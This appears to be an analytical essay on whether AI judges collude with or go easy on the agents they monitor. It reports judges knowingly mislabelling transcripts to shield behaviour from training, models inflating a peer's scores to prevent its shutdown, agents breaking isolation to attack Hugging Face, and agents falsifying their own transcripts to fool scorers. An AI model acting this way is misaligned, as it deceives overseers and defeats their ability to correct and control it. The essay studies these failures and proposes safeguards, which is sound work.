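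This argument is weak where it moves from shared weights to shared verdicts. Instances with identical weights respond alike to the same text, but the agent and the judge read different texts and have different jobs. Whether the judge stays quiet should therefore depend on why the agent misbehaved. If the agent skipped the test because it was fixated on finishing its task, its copy has no reason to protect it. The copy's task is to find misconduct, and the same fixation might make it search harder. Much of the misconduct that OpenAI's monitor has caught seems to be of this kind. An aim that extends beyond one session, such as keeping models like itself in use, is more dangerous because a judge with the same aim would damage it by reporting the skipped test.

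A fresh instance would collude only under certain conditions:

- It notices the concealed skip.
- It has a reason to hide the skip that outweighs the instruction to report it.
- In some versions of the argument, it recognises the agent as a copy of itself.

Whether a judge can recognize a transcript from its own copy matters only if it would protect its copies but not other models. A judge that protects AI systems in general, or that shares the agent's aim, can collude without knowing which model the agent was. The prompt might also reveal which model produced the transcript, or the judge might guess that it was a copy, since developers often use a model to check its own copies.

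The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Capable models can notice a disabled test when the log shows it, but they often miss subtler faults, as Kaddour and colleagues found with patches for difficult coding problems. There is less evidence that models recognize their own writing, because models shown a single text rarely identify it as their own. The evidence that a judge can have a reason to hide something comes mainly from experiments in which the conduct wasn't deceptive.

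### Judges that knowingly gave the wrong label

Lynch and colleagues ran the clearest of these experiments. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction from its operator, the person or company it is working for. In some, the operator wants help with an experiment designed to distress AI models, and in others, with work that supports a system for surveillance of citizens. The judge must label whether the model followed the operator's instructions, and the correct label is always "non-compliant".

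The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what they told the judge about the use of its label. In the standard version, the developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage such behaviour in future models. In the reversed version, it would do this with transcripts labelled compliant. A third version left out the consequence. These are the results for the standard version, with 90 judgments by each model:

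| Judge | Relation to the model in the transcripts | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same weights | 82.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Same developer | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same developer | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same developer | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same developer | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Other developer | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Other developer | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Other developer | 11.1% |
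| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Other developer | 1.1% |

In the reasoning the researchers quote, Claude judges acknowledge the refusal and then argue that the correct label would train away good behaviour. The experiment supports this motive. When the researchers reversed the consequence of the label, Opus 4.8's share of wrong labels fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent and Mythos Preview's from 85.6 to 16.7 percent. The transcripts were no easier to read, so failure to notice the refusal can't explain most of the errors in the standard version.

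A fresh instance of Sonnet 4.6 judged sessions produced by its own weights, which is the situation the collusion argument describes. But the other Claude judges, with different weights, gave wrong labels about as often. These models' shared values probably matter more than identical weights, so replacing a fresh instance with another model from the same developer may add little protection.

Recognising the author doesn't seem to have been necessary either, since a judge can evidently identify with an agent while being wrong about who it was. In one case, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the correct label would train future versions of itself to avoid "what I just did", apparently meaning the refusal, which Sonnet 4.6 had produced.

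The table can't show that other developers' models are more honest judges, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to see as morally important and didn't search equally for conduct that GPT or Gemini models might defend. The refusals were also open and made for ethical reasons. A judge would protect the billing agent in the same way only if it considered a hidden skip worth defending, which seems much less likely.

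Investigators can reduce the problem by changing what they ask. A stricter definition of compliance, which counted any refusal as non-compliant whatever the reason, lowered the Claude judges' rate of wrong labels to between 6.7 and 23.3 percent in the standard version. Several of these judges then often declined to give a label, so the investigator at least knows that something is wrong. When the researchers kept the original definition but added an official option to decline, the Claude judges mostly used it, though Sonnet 4.6 still returned the wrong label 26.7 percent of the time.

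### Leniency with the same result

A judge that clears the billing session may have overlooked the disabled test, or it may have noticed the test and sincerely considered disabling it acceptable, perhaps because it applies the same low standard as the agent. Neither is collusion, which would involve the judge recognising the deception and covering for the agent, but the company gets the same wrong verdict in all three cases.

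Rivera and colleagues faced this difficulty when they gave ordinary versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B examples of an AI recommending a choice that would undermine safety research. The models approved 71 to 79 percent of the bad recommendations, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of the examples. They therefore counted an approval as collusion only if the judge's reasoning identified the sabotage. If they had counted every approval, they would have mistaken many failures to notice sabotage for collusion. Their rule can miss collusion, though, because a judge that recognized the sabotage but didn't mention it in its written reasoning would appear merely incompetent.

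Leniency is weak evidence of scheming because ordinary judges are often lenient. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a judge is scheming. Suppose also that a scheming judge would clear 90 percent of bad sessions, and an ordinary one would clear 40 percent because the skips are well hidden. If the judge clears a bad session, the investigator's estimate that it is scheming should rise to only 2.2 percent.

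Ten such verdicts would raise the probability to about 97 percent if they were independent evidence, but they rarely are. For example, a judge that isn't colluding but doesn't understand how the test program reports a skip will clear all ten sessions because of that same misunderstanding.

A more informative test keeps the session the same and changes the judge's reason for hiding something, as Lynch and colleagues did. When they didn't mention any consequence, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8 percent of the time. The errors they inspected in this version usually came from loopholes in the definition, such as treating a refusal as compliance with a higher rule, which looks like leniency. The rate rose to 85.6 percent when the correct label threatened the behaviour, and that increase doesn't look like leniency. The division isn't exact, because even when no consequence was stated,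 the judge was told that it was part of a training pipeline and could have guessed how the developer would use its labels.

For the billing session, the investigator could tell the judge in half of the runs that a flag will lead the company to retire the agent, and in the other half that it will lead to a small software fix. A judge that overlooks the skip should fail to report it about equally often in both halves. If the judge reports the skip only when told that a flag leads to a software fix, it probably noticed the skip in the other runs too. Equal reporting rates would be less conclusive, because a scheming judge might suspect a test or assume that flags are always bad for the agent.

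A judge that knowingly returns a false label isn't necessarily scheming. Many of the Claude judges wrote their objections in reasoning that the researchers could read. These judges were trying to influence training without permission, which is a serious fault in a judge, but they weren't hiding their aims from anyone who checked the reasoning.

Other kinds of collusion may remain after developers catch a judge colluding and correct it. In experiments with monitors deliberately trained to collude, Rivera and colleagues found that correcting one known kind reduced other kinds but didn't eliminate them.

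### Inflated scores for a peer facing shutdown

A judge might also give a false verdict to spare another model from the consequences. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect a "peer" from being shut down when nobody has asked them to. Of the tactics they studied, inflating the peer's scores is the closest to misjudging a transcript.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication posted on LessWrong in 2026, gives the most detailed account of the scoring tasks. In one task, the judge summarises a year of the peer's financial results and grades them from A to C under company guidelines. The results show steady losses, so the honest grade is C, which triggers a shutdown. In the other task, the judge scores 20 of the peer's outputs against a benchmark, and the company will retire the peer if its total falls below a threshold.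 The researchers designed the outputs to fail, using factual questions, creative word associations and fictional "harmful" outputs in which content related to the colour red stood in for real harm.

The judge also receives a record of its past work with the peer, through a company file, a stored memory or a file combined with the system prompt. The record includes a trust score, which is 9.5 out of 10 if the peer was cooperative, 5.2 if the relationship was mixed and 2.1 if the peer was uncooperative. The judge receives no instruction to protect the peer.

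The version for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, covers eight models. Two are from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.2). The other three, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, are open-weight models from Chinese companies. Press accounts from April 2026 mention only seven. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lists the same models except Claude Opus 4.5, so the earlier version didn't include that model.

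All eight models protected the peer in at least some of the ways tested, and did so more often when it had been cooperative. The conference abstract gives rates of "up to 99%", but this is the maximum across all the tactics, so it doesn't establish how often models inflated scores. Kahn's most striking figures, 99.7 and 97 percent, are for tactics other than score inflation. The replication reports score inflation rates as differences from a baseline. If a judge passes the failing peer in 30 percent of runs and the baseline is 10 percent, the reported rate is 20 percent.

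Some of the inflation was clearly deliberate. The researchers asked models to write their reasoning on a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct, because it expected this to raise the peer's score above the threshold. These judges noticed the failures and had a reason to hide them. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often openly refused to do work that would lead to a shutdown, which delays the evaluation but doesn't corrupt it.

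This is still weak evidence for collusion between copies. The abstract, the replication and the press accounts describe the peer as another model or agent, and none specifies whether it has the same weights as the judge. The scoring tasks also use prepared outputs, so the judge's relationship with the peer comes from the documents the judge reads. The peer had performed badly, but it had not deceived anyone.

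In the replication, the researchers kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models they tested, the amount of protection didn't differ significantly between the human and the AI peer, which casts further doubt on the idea that models are loyal to their own kind. Potter's team had speculated about "AI solidarity" (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*), but also about a general aversion to harming others. The result fits the second explanation better. A fresh instance with such an aversion might still protect the billing agent from being retired, but so could a judge from another company.

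The scenarios have also drawn criticism for being artificial. They take place in a fictional company, and the judge reads about both the trust score and the coming shutdown. A model may be acting out a familiar story about loyal partners, and the paper lists role-play and patterns from training data among the possible explanations. Research by Google DeepMind found that some earlier shutdown experiments depended on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal, and that sabotage fell to almost nothing without that language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts didn't contain such language. This answers that objection, but the prominent relationship history could still have a similar effect.

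The size of the effect is uncertain too. The replication tested five of the models and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model behind the service. A published rate may therefore not apply to the judge that an investigator uses months later.

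A judge may inflate its scores when its prompt suggests that a low score would harm somebody. A company questioning its billing agent can therefore leave out of the judge's prompt that the agent faces retirement, since the judge can check whether a test ran without that information.

### When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed its own model's transcripts

An investigation in the summer of 2026 relied on an untrusted monitor to study a real incident. That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

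OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence at its offices over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of HPIM (highly persistent internal model), an internal OpenAI research model. About 5 percent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also used for their analysis. The largest set of transcripts contained 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from Sol, so the judge was a fresh instance of the acting model for about a tenth of that set and a different OpenAI model for the rest.

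The investigators couldn't question HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI stated that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators had to rely on what the agents had left behind, which was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board.

Three people could not read that much in six days, so Sol did most of the analysis. The investigators chose the behaviours to look for, such as attempts to deceive humans, and ran twelve searches. In each, Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to the transcripts when necessary, and wrote up conclusions. These agents often managed teams of other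 agents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages.

The investigators themselves read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts. Sol picked most of those parts, but some were chosen at random and OpenAI staff suggested others. The investigators tried to spot-check the conclusions but found this difficult, because short passages were hard to interpret without context and Sol's write-ups often obscured the most important findings. They acknowledge that in practice they had to defer substantially to Sol.

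The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so Sol helped estimate the times. The investigators compared a sample of 20 estimates with the true times from OpenAI and found them accurate to within a few minutes. But this check doesn't show whether Sol fairly explained why an agent did something.

Wijk and colleagues found several errors in the analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Any unreliable analyst could make errors like these. Wijk and colleagues also found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which is more relevant to collusion. They worry that this made its summaries too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception.

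In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face program and gave it an innocent-looking description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the behaviour, it suggested the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators didn't see either Sol agent plainly lie and had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose.

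That is an example of leniency, but it doesn't establish collusion. The leniency doesn't seem limited to Sol's own copies, since most of the agents in the transcripts were HPIM. The investigators also suspect that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which wouldn't obviously protect anyone. A better test of favouritism would compare Sol's accounts of similar acts by Sol and by HPIM, ideally with a third company's model describing the same acts.

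The investigators nevertheless write that their process was not robust to deliberate deception, and that they can't rule out that Sol lied or presented a misleading picture. Sol instances had already cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made the Sol instances doing the analysis more likely to think of colluding. The investigators noticed no specific lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

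A dishonest analyst could most easily distort the conclusions about what the agents didn't do or why they acted. When Sol reported that an agent had attacked Hugging Face, it could point to the place in the transcript for a person to check, but a person had no such passage to check when Sol reported nothing. Sol's involvement is therefore much less of a reason to doubt that the attack happened as described, which Hugging Face's own account also supports.

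The incident is some evidence that instances of similar models can cooperate easily. Agents often seemed to understand messages too short to make sense on their own, and the investigators suggest that the agents shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Many also took risks with their own tasks to help the group. But these agents had a message board, a common goal and, according to one OpenAI researcher, some training in working with other agents, so their behaviour doesn't establish that a judge with none of these would cover for an agent it only reads about.

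### Falsified transcripts

The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those in the investigation. All the falsifications they found were small tests that were obvious once found, and they found no case in which an agent had used one to achieve something larger.

The true number of falsifications is probably somewhat higher. An early search for deception missed them, and a later search specifically for them still missed several, including one by the agent that started the main message board. The investigators can't rule out subtler cases designed to be harder to find.

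Falsification is a problem for every judge that relies on the transcript, however independent the judge is. If the billing agent had changed the record to show 42 passing tests, a fresh instance and a different-model judge would both conclude that the agent's report was accurate, because both would be reading the same false line. The acting model might still have its reasoning about the change in its context, but an agent that had falsified the record would be unlikely to answer honestly.

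The agents' reasoning revealed more than the record of their actions. In their reasoning, the agents often said outright that they wanted to alter the transcript, and a search found no evidence that they manipulated this reasoning to fool the scorer. A developer can therefore improve a judge's chance of detecting a false record by giving it the raw reasoning.

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. In the cases the investigators saw, this scorer was the one the agents wanted to fool. That motive is awkward for anyone who relies on judges, because an agent that expects a judge to read its transcript has a reason to tamper with the transcript.

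Records that the agent can't change offer some protection. Wijk and colleagues could compare the transcripts with a separate copy of the message board. They had Sol trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and Sol found the exact action for 93. This mainly tested whether the transcripts were complete, and the board itself wasn't entirely safe from tampering. More simply, the billing company can take the agent's code, restore the original test file and run all 42 tests on a machine the agent has never had access to.
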